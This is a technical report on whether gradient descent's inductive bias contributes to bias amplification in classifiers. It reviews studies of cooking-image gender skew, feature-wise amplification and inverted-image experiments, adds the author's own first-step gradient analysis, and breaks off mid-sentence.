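# Gradient descent's inductive bias as a source of bias amplification in classifiers

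## What bias amplification is, and what gradient descent prefers

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of several classes, such as "cooking" or "driving" for a photograph. Developers fit it to labelled training examples, which often contain uneven patterns, such as more women than men in the pictures of cooking. A classifier can reproduce such a pattern. In bias amplification it goes further, and its predictions or errors differ between classes or groups by more than the training data account for. A group is a set of examples that share some attribute, such as the sex of the person in the picture.

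Nearly all neural networks learn by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on the training examples. Many different parameter settings may fit those examples equally well, and gradient descent tends to reach some of them rather than others, or to reach some sooner. Researchers call this tendency the inductive bias, or implicit bias, of gradient descent. "Bias" in this sense does not mean unfairness. The question for this report is whether inductive bias can still produce unfair bias, or whether the data, the sample size and the model are enough to explain amplification.

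### Women and cooking

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) provided the example that made bias amplification widely known. The paper used imSitu, a collection of images each labeled with an activity and the people and things that play a role in it, including the agent, the person performing the activity. For cooking, the agent was a man in 33% of the training images but in only 16% of the trained model's predictions for new images, so the women's share rose from about 67% to 84%.

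These figures also appear in other forms, which are easy to confuse. The paper's abstract gives 33% and 68%, the gaps between the women's and men's shares in the training data and in the model's predictions. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) gives ratios instead, with women twice as likely as men to be the cook in the data and five times as likely in the predictions.

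Cooking was one of the stronger cases. Over 212 activities, the share of the over-represented sex rose by 0.050 on average, and fewer than half of the activities (45.75%) showed amplification. The average rise was larger, 0.072, where one sex already held more than 70% of the agent roles. For instance, men made up 87.8% of the agents in training images of "tuning" and 100% in the predictions. In a second task, covering 66 kinds of object in the MS-COCO image collection, the average rise was 0.036.

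The study is weak evidence about gradient descent because its models were conditional random fields, which score combinations of labels together. "Cooking" and "woman" can therefore raise each other's score regardless of what is in the image. Another kind of model might have behaved differently, and Zhao and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether different predictors amplify bias more or less.

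The decision threshold also mattered. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the released MS-COCO predictions and found that the model labelled 75.6% of the people as men, although 71.2% were men. They moved the threshold between "man" and "woman" until the predicted and actual shares matched on held-out data. Without retraining, this reduced average amplification on the test images from 0.040 to 0.001. Training may well have caused the model to over-predict men, but because changing the threshold nearly eliminated the amplification, the result provides little evidence about what gradient descent does inside the model.

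### Three measures

Zhao and colleagues' measure takes the share of women (or men) among the predicted examples of an activity and subtracts the share in the training data. It is unreliable when base rates are unequal. MS-COCO contains about two and a half times as many men as women, and men appear in 56% of the images with ovens. The measure therefore classes ovens as associated with men, although 56% is well below men's share of the whole dataset. The model exaggerated the link between women and ovens, but the measure gave −0.10, a reduction in bias.

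The studies in the following sections mostly rely on three other measures. The simplest is the skew in predicted class rates, which Leino and colleagues define for two classes coded 0 and 1:

skew = E[h(x) − y]

Here x is an input, y is its true class, h(x) is the predicted class, and E is the average over the population the data come from. The skew is the rate at which the classifier predicts class 1 minus the rate at which class 1 occurs. If class 1 makes up half the population and the classifier predicts it 55% of the time, the skew is 0.05. This definition does not involve groups. Because a single training sample can produce a skew by chance, Leino and colleagues call bias systematic only when the average skew over many training samples is not zero.

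The second measure does involve groups. BiasAmp, in the version of Wang and Russakovsky that runs from group to class, compares how often the model predicts a class within each group with how often the class truly occurs there:

Δ(a, t) = P(predicted class is t | group a) − P(true class is t | group a)

BiasAmp = average over all groups a and classes t of s(a, t) × Δ(a, t)

The sign s(a, t) is +1 if class t and group a occur together more often than they would if they were independent, and −1 otherwise. Bias amplification is therefore positive when the predictions strengthen an existing association in either direction. Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) caution in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* that a value of zero means the predictions are exactly as biased as the labels, which may be very biased. A negative value means that the model weakens the association.

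BiasAmp can miss bias when every class contains the same proportion of each group. There is then no association to amplify, so BiasAmp is zero. In *DPA*, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) describe a set of cooking pictures with equal numbers of men and women, in which most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men do not. If the hairnets are unlabelled, the data look balanced, but a model can still learn a link between hairnets, women and cooking.

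The third measure suits balanced data, since it starts from errors instead of associations. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, take two groups of equal size and train one model on each group alone, then another model on both together:

separate gap = accuracy on A of the model for A − accuracy on B of the model for B

joint gap = accuracy on A of the shared model − accuracy on B of the shared model

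k = joint gap / separate gap

Group A is the one on which separate training gives the higher accuracy. The separate gap measures how much harder group B is for this kind of model. If the joint gap is larger, k exceeds 1 and the shared model has widened the difference, which Bell and Sagun call difficulty amplification. Suppose separate models reach 90% on group A and 80% on group B, while a shared model reaches 92% and 76%. The gap grows from 10 points to 16, so k is 1.6. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) makes the same comparison using expected test errors instead of accuracies, which makes it easier to analyze mathematically.

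These measures can give different results for the same classifier. Suppose there are two groups of 100 people, with 60 actual positives in group A and 40 in group B. A model predicts 70 positives in A and 30 in B, with the fewest errors those totals allow, which are 10 false positives in A and 10 false negatives in B. The predicted and actual totals are both 100, so the skew is 0. Both groups have a 10% error rate, so the joint gap is also 0 and there can be no difficulty amplification. But BiasAmp is 0.10, because the predicted positive rate is ten points above the actual rate in A, where the actual rate was already higher, and ten points below it in B.

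Small changes to the predictions give the other disagreements. The first row of the table is the model just described.

| Positives predicted in A and B | Errors in A and B | Skew | BiasAmp | Joint gap in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 and 30 | 10 and 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 70 and 50 | 10 and 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 and 40 | 0 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 points |

In the last row, the model predicts the right number of positives in group B, but ten of the people it labels positive are actually negative. This harm shows up only in the comparison of accuracies, and whether it counts as amplification depends on how well a separate model would have done on group B. A finding of "no amplification" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

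### How gradient descent works

Write w for the list of a model's parameters and L(w) for the loss, a number that grows as the model fits the training examples worse. The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent steps the opposite way, again and again:

w(t + 1) = w(t) − η ∇L(w(t))

The step size η is a small positive number. In practice, most developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Theorists often let the steps become infinitely small, so that the parameters follow a smooth path, dw/dt = −∇L(w), called gradient flow. Vardi (2022) notes in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that gradient flow is usually easier to analyse.

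The update rule does not refer to groups, so gradient descent can treat them unequally only through the solution it reaches or the order in which it learns things along the way.

### Where training ends

An overparameterised model has more parameters than training examples and can usually fit the examples exactly in infinitely many ways. All these solutions have zero loss, so the path gradient descent takes determines which one the model learns.

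This is easiest to see in linear regression. The model predicts w·x, a weighted sum of the features in x, and the loss is the squared error. The gradient for each training example is a multiple of that example's input, so if w starts at zero, it always remains a linear combination of the training inputs. Exactly one perfect fit has that form. Any other perfect fit equals this one plus a component at right angles to all the training inputs, which makes w longer without changing the training predictions. Gradient descent from zero therefore ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm, that is, the shortest w.

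A single training example shows how gradient descent favors large features. Let the features be (2, 1) and the target 5. The weights (2.5, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1) all give 5, so all have zero loss. Gradient descent from zero ends at (2, 1), the solution with the smallest norm. The first feature is twice as large as the second but contributes four times as much to the prediction, 4 units against 1, although either feature alone could fit the target. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) makes the general point that large features need only small weights, so the smallest-norm solution relies on them more. If the large feature indicates a person's group and the small one indicates the class, most of the prediction will come from the group feature.

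Classification needs a different argument, because the usual loss has no minimum to arrive at. Logistic regression with classes coded −1 and +1 uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y w·x)) for each example. When some boundary separates the two classes perfectly, making w longer always lowers the loss a little more, so w grows without limit. Only its direction matters for the predicted class. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction converges to the maximum-margin solution, the separating boundary that lies farthest from the nearest training points. Formally, it is the direction of the vector that solves

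minimise ‖w‖² subject to y w·x ≥ 1 for every training example

The reason is the tail of the loss. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary, its contribution to the gradient shrinks roughly as exp(−y w·x). As w grows, the contributions of distant examples shrink much faster than those of the nearest ones, and eventually the nearest examples alone determine the direction of w. A few points close to the boundary can therefore determine where it lies, so it matters which group they belong to.

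Gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction extremely slowly. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps, but for almost all datasets the distance to that direction falls only as 1/log t. Ignoring constants, reducing the distance to 0.1 takes about 22,000 steps, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 485 million. The result may still matter for real training runs, because in the simulations in Bao (2026), *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, w turned most of the way towards the maximum-margin direction early on and then mainly grew longer. Bao proves a weaker guarantee, which covers early alignment up to a cosine of roughly the square root of the margin, for inputs of length at most 1. With a margin of 0.25, that is a cosine of roughly 0.5, or an angle of about 60 degrees.

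Researchers only partly know how much of this carries over to deep networks. Vardi describes a similar result for networks whose output scales with a fixed power of their parameters. If the loss becomes small enough, gradient flow in these networks approaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, measured in parameter space. That point may not be the true maximum. For other networks, including widely used residual networks, Vardi's survey described the implicit bias as poorly understood. The architecture can also change what gradient descent favours. In linear networks with diagonal weight matrices, for example, it tends towards solutions that use few features.

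### What training learns first

The other kind of preference concerns timing. Suppose the loss is quadratic, a bowl that may be steep in some directions and shallow in others. Let c be the curvature of the bowl along one of its axes, and e(t) the distance still to go along that axis after training time t. Gradient flow gives

de/dt = −c e, and therefore e(t) = e(0) exp(−c t)

Each error shrinks exponentially, at a rate set by its curvature. With c = 1, less than 1% of the error is left at time 5. With c = 0.1, 61% is left then, and the error takes until time 50 to fall as far. If training stops at time 5, the model has gone more than 99% of the way along the first direction but only 39% along the second, even if both matter equally for correct predictions.

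In linear regression the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the feature covariance matrix, which roughly measure how strongly the inputs vary along each direction. If the features are uncorrelated, one with three times the standard deviation of another is learned nine times as fast. Lavie and colleagues note that similar results hold for extremely wide neural networks whose parameters barely move during training. Ordinary networks also change their internal features as they learn, so the formula is at best a guide to them. Still, there is experimental evidence that real networks learn in a regular order. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, summarise work in which networks first picked up differences between the class averages, then the covariances, and only later more complicated statistics. The tendency of trained networks to learn and rely on simple features before complex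 ones is called simplicity bias.

The exponential formula also explains the smallest-norm solution. An overparameterised linear model has directions in which the training examples do not vary, so c = 0 and exp(−c t) stays at 1. In those directions the parameters keep their starting value, and if that value is zero, they add nothing to the norm of w.

In practice, the two preferences differ in how their effects on bias amplification change with training time. A disparity that arises because one feature is slow to learn should shrink as training continues, provided the feature's curvature is above zero, while a disparity built into the final solution should persist or grow. Measuring a model only at the end of training cannot distinguish the two.

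### What "by itself" has to mean

Wang and Russakovsky write that bias amplification is the result of the algorithm and cannot be attributed to the dataset alone. But "the algorithm" includes the type of model and the decision threshold as well as the training procedure, and their own experiment shows how much the threshold can contribute. In later work, Biderman and colleagues list as an open problem how to train an image generator to depict women in a given profession at a chosen rate. Setting the share of women in the training data to that rate is not enough, and they know of no training method that achieves it.

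The claim that gradient descent itself amplifies bias can be tested only against a stated baseline. One suitable baseline is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which picks the more probable class for every input and so has the lowest error that any classifier can reach on a known data distribution. It is a better baseline than zero amplification because optimal classifiers can also amplify bias. Only the disparity beyond the optimal classifier's might be due to training. This comparison has two limits. Researchers need to know the true distribution, which in practice means using synthetic data. Also, any method that learns from a small sample will miss the optimum to some extent, so the excess disparity could reflect the shortage of examples more than the way gradient descent uses them.

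The other test holds the data, the sample size and the model fixed and changes only the training procedure (the optimiser, the step size or the stopping time). If the disparity changes, the procedure must contribute to it. There is good reason to expect that it sometimes will change. Soudry and colleagues stress that their maximum-margin result is specific to gradient descent, and that Adam, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, has a different implicit bias. More generally, *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that optimisation can select different predictors even when their training performance is comparable.

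A change in disparity also has to be larger than the variation between runs that differ only in their random seed, which can be considerable. Wang and Russakovsky trained three network architectures five times each to judge attributes of faces. The architectures kept the same ranking in average precision, but their confidence intervals for BiasAmp overlapped too much to tell which one amplified bias the most. Of 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported a fairness metric without error bars.

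The cooking result meets neither test, because the optimal classifier for those images is unknown and the study did not compare training procedures on them. Difficulty amplification compares joint and separate training, which use the same procedure on different sets of examples. A value of k above 1 therefore means that the groups fare less equally when they share a model. It is evidence that gradient descent is responsible only if k also changes with the optimiser or the length of training.

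## Weak features that outweigh strong ones in small datasets

In a 2019 ICLR paper, Leino and colleagues described a form of bias amplification that they considered previously unreported and attributed it to gradient descent. Their example is a classifier that predicts sex from pictures of faces. Long hair, eyeliner, purses, smiles and necklaces each occur slightly more often with women, while only a few features, such as neckties and moustaches, indicate men. Each of the women's features is weak, meaning it carries only a little information about the class. If training gives all of them too much weight, the excess adds up, and the classifier predicts "woman" too often even when the training data contain equal numbers of women and men.

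"Feature-Wise Bias Amplification" (Leino et al.) measures the skew in a classifier's predicted class rates. Before attributing any skew to training, it calculates how much the best possible classifier would have.

### Skew in the best possible classifier

Suppose that within each class the features are independent and normally distributed, with the same variances in both classes. The distance D between the classes, measured in units of noise, is then given by

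D² = sum over features of (difference in class means)² / variance

Let p be the share of class 1, which is at least 1/2, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Proposition 1 in the paper gives the skew of the Bayes-optimal classifier:

β = −log(p / (1 − p)) / D

skew = 1 − p − (1 − p) Φ(β + D/2) − p Φ(β − D/2)

The optimal classifier combines all the features into a single score, which can be scaled so that class 0 averages 0, class 1 averages D and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. When the classes are equally common, the best threshold is the midpoint, D/2. When class 1 is more common, it is lower by log(p/(1 − p))/D. The two Φ terms in the formula are the shares of class 0 and class 1 that fall below the threshold.

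When p = 3/4 and D = 1/2, β is −2.20 and the threshold lies at −1.95, almost two standard deviations below the average of class 0. Only 2.6% of class 0 and 0.7% of class 1 fall below it, so the classifier predicts class 1 about 99% of the time, and its skew is about 0.24. Its accuracy is 75.1%, against 75% for always predicting class 1, because the features are so uninformative. A threshold that brought the predicted rate of class 1 back to 75% would lower accuracy to about 69%. In this sense Leino and colleagues call the amplification unavoidable. It shrinks quickly as the classes move apart, and at D = 2 it is under 4 points.

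On four real datasets, the formula roughly agrees with the skew measured in Gaussian naive Bayes, a classifier that makes the same assumptions about the features. For a drug-consumption dataset with p = 0.78 and D = 0.86, the formula gives a skew of 0.17 and the classifier had 0.12. For a diabetes dataset the formula gives 0.09 and the classifier had 0.08, and for a banknote dataset the values are 0.01 and 0.04.

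When the classes are balanced (p = 1/2), β is zero, the threshold is the midpoint, and the optimal skew is zero. This makes balanced classes a clean test, because any average skew must come from the learner or the shortage of data.

### Many weak features pointing one way

For that test, Leino and colleagues generated balanced synthetic data with two strong features and many weak ones. The first strong feature averages 1 in class 1 and 0 in class 0, and the second does the opposite. Every weak feature has the same averages as the first strong one but more noise. A strong feature, with a variance of 1, would allow 69% accuracy if used alone, while a weak feature with a variance of 3 would allow 61%.

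In the paper's terms, a feature points towards class 1 if its average is higher in class 1 than in class 0, and feature asymmetry means that more features point towards one class than the other. Nearly all the features in this data point towards class 1.

The researchers trained logistic regression with SGD on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. With the variance of the weak features fixed at 10, the model over-predicted class 1 more strongly as the number of weak features grew towards 400. More training examples reduced the effect. In another experiment, they fixed the number of weak features at 256 and raised the variance from 1 to 9. Skew appeared only when the features were noisy enough, and the noise required was higher for larger training sets. The weights on the weak features were also larger than in the optimal classifier, and this excess grew with the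 noise and shrank as the training set grew.

The results so far do not separate the effect of gradient descent from that of small samples. The evidence that gradient descent contributes comes from comparing training methods on the same kind of data. The researchers trained logistic regression with both SGD and L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from earlier gradients. They also trained a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that seeks a wide margin between the classes, with both SGD and sequential minimal optimisation (SMO), which solves the SVM problem by adjusting the influence of a few training examples at a time.

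Models trained with SGD showed nearly the same skew with each of five losses, including the logistic and SVM losses, and the skew rose with the number of weak features. L-BFGS produced a weaker skew, and in fewer configurations of the data, while the SVM trained with SMO had little. Leino and colleagues concluded that SGD causes the effect, rather than any particular loss.

### What the first step of training does

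Their paper does not derive the mechanism, but a short calculation, which is not theirs, reproduces the size of the effect. Suppose that all the weights w and the intercept b, the constant that the model adds to its score, start at zero. The model then gives every example a probability of 1/2. In the first step of logistic regression, each example pushes w in proportion to (y − 1/2)x and b in proportion to (y − 1/2). Averaged over a training set with equal classes, this gives

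change in w ∝ average of x in class 1 − average of x in class 0

change in b = 0

The first gradient step gives a feature more weight the more its averages differ between the classes, regardless of its variance, whereas the optimal weights divide that difference by the variance. On the synthetic data, the first step moves w in the direction (1, −1, 1, ..., 1), while the optimal direction when the weak features have a variance of 3 is (1, −1, 1/3, ..., 1/3). The weak features therefore get three times their optimal weight relative to the strong ones. This looks like the overuse of weak features that Leino and colleagues describe.

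The synthetic dataset in the paper's main results has 1,000 weak features of variance 3. With the first-step weights, the average score is 1,001 for class 1 and −1 for class 0, and the standard deviation within each class is √3,002, or about 55. The model predicts class 1 when the score is above zero. Practically all new class 1 examples score above zero, but so do 49.3% of class 0 examples, because their average is very close to zero compared with the standard deviation. The model therefore predicts class 1 for 74.6% of examples, a skew of 24.6 points, with an accuracy of 75.4%. The paper reports a skew of 24.1 points and an accuracy of 74.9%.

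The types of error match too. An error rate of 25.1% and a skew of 24.1 points imply that 24.6% of all test examples were false positives and 0.5% were false negatives. The trained classifier therefore labeled only about half of class 0 correctly, no better than chance, but nearly all of class 1.

On this dataset, almost all of the skew comes from the misplaced boundary and very little from the excess weight on the weak features. Replacing the first-step weights with the optimal ones while leaving the intercept at zero reduces the skew only from 24.6 to 23.9 points. Keeping the first-step weights but moving the threshold to a score of 500, the midpoint between the class averages, puts both classes about nine standard deviations from the boundary, which practically eliminates errors.

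Training steps after the first could move the intercept, but with few examples and many features, the model has another way to reduce its training loss. Each training example contributed to the class averages, so the weights contain a trace of its noise. With 50 training examples per class, this trace lowers the score of a class 0 training example by about 60 (3,000 / 50) compared with a new example. After the first step, about 85% of the class 0 training examples are already on the correct side, against 51% of new ones. Examples far on the correct side barely affect the gradient, so few are left to push the intercept down. With 500 examples per class, the trace lowers the score by only about 6, and 55% of the class 0 training examples are on the correct side, so many more continue to push the intercept down.

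This may also explain why Leino and colleagues found that skew appeared only with enough noise. The first step alone cannot explain it, because with 256 weak features the skew after that step is about 24 points whether the variance is 1 or 9. With 50 examples per class, however, the share of class 0 training examples on the correct side after one step rises from about 65% at variance 1 to about 80% at variance 9. Noisier features make it easier to fit the training examples individually, which leaves the boundary in the wrong place. The calculation covers only one step on the full training set, whereas SGD updates the model after each example, so its intercept does not stay exactly at zero.

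### It matters where zero is

If the intercept is the problem, the effect should depend on which value of each feature is coded as zero, even though that choice doesn't change how informative the features are. A symmetry argument, also absent from the paper, shows that the effect does depend on this coding.

Reflecting every example of the synthetic data through the midpoint between the class means and swapping the labels leaves the distribution unchanged, because the classes are equally common and have the same variances. Any training sample is therefore as likely as its mirror image. A learner that is unaffected by where the origin lies, and treats both directions of each feature alike, will turn a mirrored sample into a mirrored classifier, whose skew has the opposite sign. The skew of such a learner averages to zero over all samples, so there is no systematic bias as Leino and colleagues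 define it.

The result of gradient descent started from zero depends on where the origin is, but this causes no problem on centred data. Once each feature's training-set average is subtracted, the mirror image of an example x is −x, and the mirrored sample leads to the same weights and the opposite intercept at every training step. This holds for any number of examples, weak features or training steps, even if the weak features have far too much weight. Overweighted weak features that nearly all point to class 1 are therefore not enough on their own to cause systematic skew.

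Two changes to the synthetic data make the same point. Multiply half of the weak features by −1, and the share of features pointing to class 1 falls from 99.9% to about 50%. Gradient descent from zero responds by reversing the signs of those weights, so every prediction and the entire skew stay the same. Alternatively, subtract 1 from every weak feature. They all still point to class 1, but the model now over-predicts class 0 by the same amount. After the first step, the score halfway between the class means μ₀ and μ₁ is proportional to

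(‖μ₁‖² − ‖μ₀‖²) / 2

and the model favours whichever class has its mean farther from the origin.

The original example is still relevant. A feature that records the presence of eyeliner or a necklace is zero when the item is absent, so the class with more such features tends to lie farther from the origin. The same applies to the last hidden layer of many neural networks, whose outputs cannot be negative. In these cases, feature asymmetry can be a reasonable guide to the direction of the skew. But a developer could remove the average effect on the synthetic data by centring the features, without discarding any of them.

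The intercept converges slowly because gradient descent treats it as the weight of one more feature, whose value is always 1. On the synthetic data, the optimal intercept is −500 times a typical first-step weight. Large, uncentred inputs make the problem worse. In an example from Willamette University lecture notes, a model that predicts from a car's weight, about 3,000 pounds on average, needs a step size below 10⁻⁷ to remain stable. At that step size, the intercept takes about ten million steps to correct an error of 0.1. The notes recommend rescaling every input to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

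Leino and colleagues trained their linear models with a class from the scikit-learn library. The documentation for a release from about that time, scikit-learn's *sklearn.linear_model.SGDClassifier*, also advises that data should have zero mean and unit variance for best results. By default, that release made five passes over the training data. A later guide, scikit-learn's *Stochastic Gradient Descent*, suggests that SGD converges after seeing roughly a million training examples, or 10,000 passes over a dataset of 100. Leino and colleagues report neither the number of passes they used for their linear models nor any rescaling.

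Whether longer training would remove the skew depends on the penalty. By default, scikit-learn penalises large weights but not the intercept. Shifting the features changes neither the fit nor the penalty as long as the intercept shifts to compensate, so the exact minimum does not depend on the origin and has no average skew on the synthetic data. If the researchers kept the default, their 24 points indicate unfinished training. Gradient descent without a penalty behaves differently. Soudry and colleagues point out that if the intercept is an ordinary weight on a constant feature, gradient descent on separable data tends towards the solution that minimises ‖w‖² + b², while a standard SVM minimises ‖w‖² alone. Training therefore restrains the intercept however long it runs, and the symmetry argument does not rule out skew on uncentred data.

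The comparison of training methods fits this account fairly well. A standard SVM leaves the intercept free, and the version trained with SMO had little skew. The SGD models shared a slow intercept, which would explain why changing the loss made so little difference. L-BFGS also uses gradients and may stop before the intercept has converged, but this is a guess without the fitted intercepts. However, the SVM trained with SMO used C = 1.0, which for 100 examples corresponds to a penalty of 0.01 in the SGD version, a hundred times the SGD default. Unless the researchers matched the two, the comparison changed the strength of the penalty as well as the optimiser.

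The excessive weights are weaker evidence against gradient descent than they seem. Logistic regression is normally fitted by finding the maximum-likelihood weights, which make the observed labels most probable. With many features, these weights are too large whatever algorithm finds them. In *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, Sur and Candès (2018) simulated 4,000 examples with 800 features and obtained weights about 1.5 times the true ones on average. Their theory covers data that no boundary separates perfectly. When a boundary does separate the classes, as is likely in much of the synthetic data here, the size of the unpenalised weights depends on when training stops. In either case, scaling up the weights and the intercept by the same factor does not change the predicted classes.

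The data and the type of model allow a classifier with no skew and almost no errors, but SGD as the researchers ran it produced a skew of 24 points. That skew comes from starting at zero and moving the intercept slowly. Both are properties of the training procedure, so this is still an inductive bias of gradient descent, though it is more a preference for boundaries near the origin than for weak features.

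### Removing features

Leino and colleagues instead tried to reduce the skew by deleting features from trained models. Both their methods rank features by influence, the average rate at which the model's output changes with the feature. In a linear model, a feature's influence is its weight. In a neural network, they treat the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the features and the final layer as a linear model.

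The first method, feature parity, removes features that point to the over-represented side, starting with the least influential, until equal numbers point to each class. It also adjusts the intercept for the removed features, so any improvement may come partly from moving the threshold. The second method, influence-directed experts, keeps the α features with the most positive influence and the β features with the most negative influence, and sets all other weights to zero. It searches for the α and β that minimize skew while keeping training error no higher than the original model's.

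The comparison method was ℓ1 regularisation, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and drives many of them to exactly zero. The table gives results for deep networks on two image datasets (CIFAR10 and CelebA) and for logistic regression trained by SGD on eight datasets, with skews in percentage points.

| Dataset | Examples | Features towards class 1 | Skew before | After parity | After experts | After ℓ1 | Accuracy before | Accuracy after experts |
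|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (birds and frogs) | 12,000 | 52.0% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 0.4 | – | 93.0% | 94.0% |
| CelebA ("attractive") | 202,599 | 50.2% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 0.2 | – | 79.6% | 79.9% |
| Arcene | 200 | 57.7% | 2.7 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 68.9% | 74.2% |
| Colon | 62 | 51.0% | 23.1 | 22.9 | 22.6 | 35.5 | 58.5% | 58.7% |
| Glioma | 85 | 54.8% | 17.4 | 17.4 | 12.2 | 17.0 | 76.3% | 76.7% |
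| Micromass | 571 | 54.1% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| PC/Mac | 3,289 | 60.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| Prostate | 102 | 44.4% | 47.3 | 47.2 | 9.8 | 28.1 | 52.7% | 90.2% |
| Smokers | 187 | 50.4% | 47.4 | 45.4 | 8.0 | 33.0 | 50.0% | 59.0% |
| Synthetic | 100 | 99.9% | 24.1 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 5.7 | 74.9% | 74.8% |

The experts method worked best on seven of the ten datasets, although the paper's text says eight. Its clearest success was on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, where a network labelled people "attractive" 7.7 percentage points too often. The method cut this to 0.2 points and raised accuracy slightly. On prostate data it reduced the skew from 47.3 points to 9.8 and raised accuracy from 52.7% (57.7% in the text) to 90.2%. But the original prostate model had failed to train, predicting class 1 for about 98% of cases when only 51% belonged to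 it. The data had 5,966 features for 102 patients and apparently wasn't rescaled, so training plausibly failed because the intercept changed too slowly or the step size was unsuitable.

ℓ1 regularisation had no effect on the skew in the micromass and PC/Mac data and barely any on glioma. On the colon data it made matters worse, raising the skew from 23.1 points to 35.5. Since 64.5% of the colon examples belong to class 1 and the resulting accuracy was also 64.5%, the penalised model was evidently predicting class 1 for everyone. On the synthetic data, however, ℓ1 did far better than either of the new methods, reducing the skew to 5.7 points at the cost of 3.5 points of accuracy. The text nevertheless states that ℓ1 never removed as much bias as they did.

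Oddly, the experts method did almost nothing on the one dataset built to show the problem. This may be because, by the first-step calculation, strong and weak features have about the same weight early in training, so ranking features by weight does not separate them. Deleting the weak features would be a poor remedy for this dataset anyway, because together they contain nearly all the information, and the two strong features alone allow an accuracy of only 76%. By the same calculation, centring the features would let even the first-step classifier get practically every new example right.

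Feature asymmetry does not predict the skews in the real datasets. The PC/Mac data have the highest share of features pointing to class 1, 60.6%, but a skew of only 1.6 points. In the prostate data, most features point to class 0, yet the model over-predicted class 1 by 47.3 points. A count of features may be too crude a measure, because it ignores how strong they are and where they lie relative to zero. Still, the real data give the proposed mechanism little direct support. Several of these datasets also have unequal classes, so some of their skew could be unavoidable.

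The results for deep networks do not identify a cause either, because the researchers did not retrain those networks with another optimiser. They also did not try refitting the intercept while keeping the weights fixed, which is the simplest alternative to deleting features. Changing a threshold nearly eliminated the average amplification in the MS-COCO predictions that Wang and Russakovsky re-examined, and it might have done the same for the 7.7 points of amplification in CelebA.

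### From classes to groups

Leino and colleagues always measure skew between classes. In their example of predicting sex from faces, the classes are also social groups, but their CelebA result is for the label "attractive", and they do not report how the 7.7 points divided between men and women. A skew between classes harms one group more than another only if the groups differ in some other way.

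Error rates can differ between groups that contain the classes in different proportions. The first-step classifier for the synthetic data misclassifies 49.3% of class 0 and almost none of class 1. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, that A is 70% class 0 and B is 30% class 0, and that within each class the features do not depend on the group. The error rate is then 34.5% in A and 14.8% in B. Despite this gap of almost 20 points, BiasAmp is −0.10, which does not indicate amplification. The true rates of class 1 are 30% in A and 70% in B, while the predicted rates are about 65% and 85%, so the link between group and class is weaker in the predictions.

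The groups may also have the same class rates but slightly different features. Suppose that, in both classes, every weak feature is on average 0.05 higher in group A than in the whole population and 0.05 lower in group B. Each shift is only about 3% of a feature's standard deviation, but over 1,000 features the shifts move the groups' average scores by 50 in opposite directions, nearly a full standard deviation of the score. Because the boundary runs through the middle of class 0, the classifier now wrongly assigns class 1 to 81% of group A's class 0 members and 18% of group B's. If the threshold were at the midpoint between the classes, neither group would have appreciable errors. Measuring difficulty amplification after the first step would not reveal this gap, because separate models for A and B, also started at zero, would make the same mistakes.

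## Images in which the group is easier to recognise than the class

In 2022 Hall and colleagues studied bias amplification between groups, using images in which they controlled how strongly group and class were linked. They found it mainly where a network could recognise the group more easily than the class.

### Photographic negatives as a group

The researchers used two standard collections, Fashion MNIST (greyscale pictures of ten kinds of clothing and accessories) and CIFAR-100 (small colour photographs of a hundred kinds of things). They merged the categories of each collection into two classes, positive and negative. To create two groups, they inverted some of the images, swapping light and dark. Inversion stands in for an attribute such as sex.

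A number ε between 0 and ½ sets how strongly group and class go together:

share of positive images inverted = ½ − ε

share of negative images inverted = ½ + ε

At ε = 0, inversion carries no information about the class. At ε = ½, every negative image is inverted and no positive one is, so a classifier could fit the training data perfectly using inversion alone. For values in between, most images (original positives and inverted negatives) match the correlation and the rest break it. With ε = 0.25 and classes of equal size, three quarters of the images match it.

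The clothing is the core feature, which determines the class in both groups. Inversion is a spurious feature, because it goes with the class in most training images but not all. Inversion is also much easier to detect than the type of clothing. Fashion MNIST pictures have black backgrounds, so the brightness of a corner is usually enough to detect inversion, whereas recognising the class requires telling several kinds of clothes apart.

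Hall and colleagues used SGD to train an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18) on Fashion MNIST and a 110-layer one (ResNet-110) on CIFAR-100. They trained for 500 epochs, or passes over the data, and after a warm-up they divided the step size by ten at epoch 250 and again at epoch 375. They trained 20 to 50 models per setting, which matters because BiasAmp can vary a lot between runs.

### Errors with and against the correlation

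The study uses BiasAmp in the direction from group to class. On these images the formula simplifies, although the simplification is not in the paper. If the classes are equally large and the test images have the same ε as the training images, BiasAmp is the share of images misclassified in line with the correlation minus the share misclassified against it. An error in line with the correlation is an original image wrongly called positive, or an inverted one wrongly called negative. Only images that break the correlation can produce such errors, so

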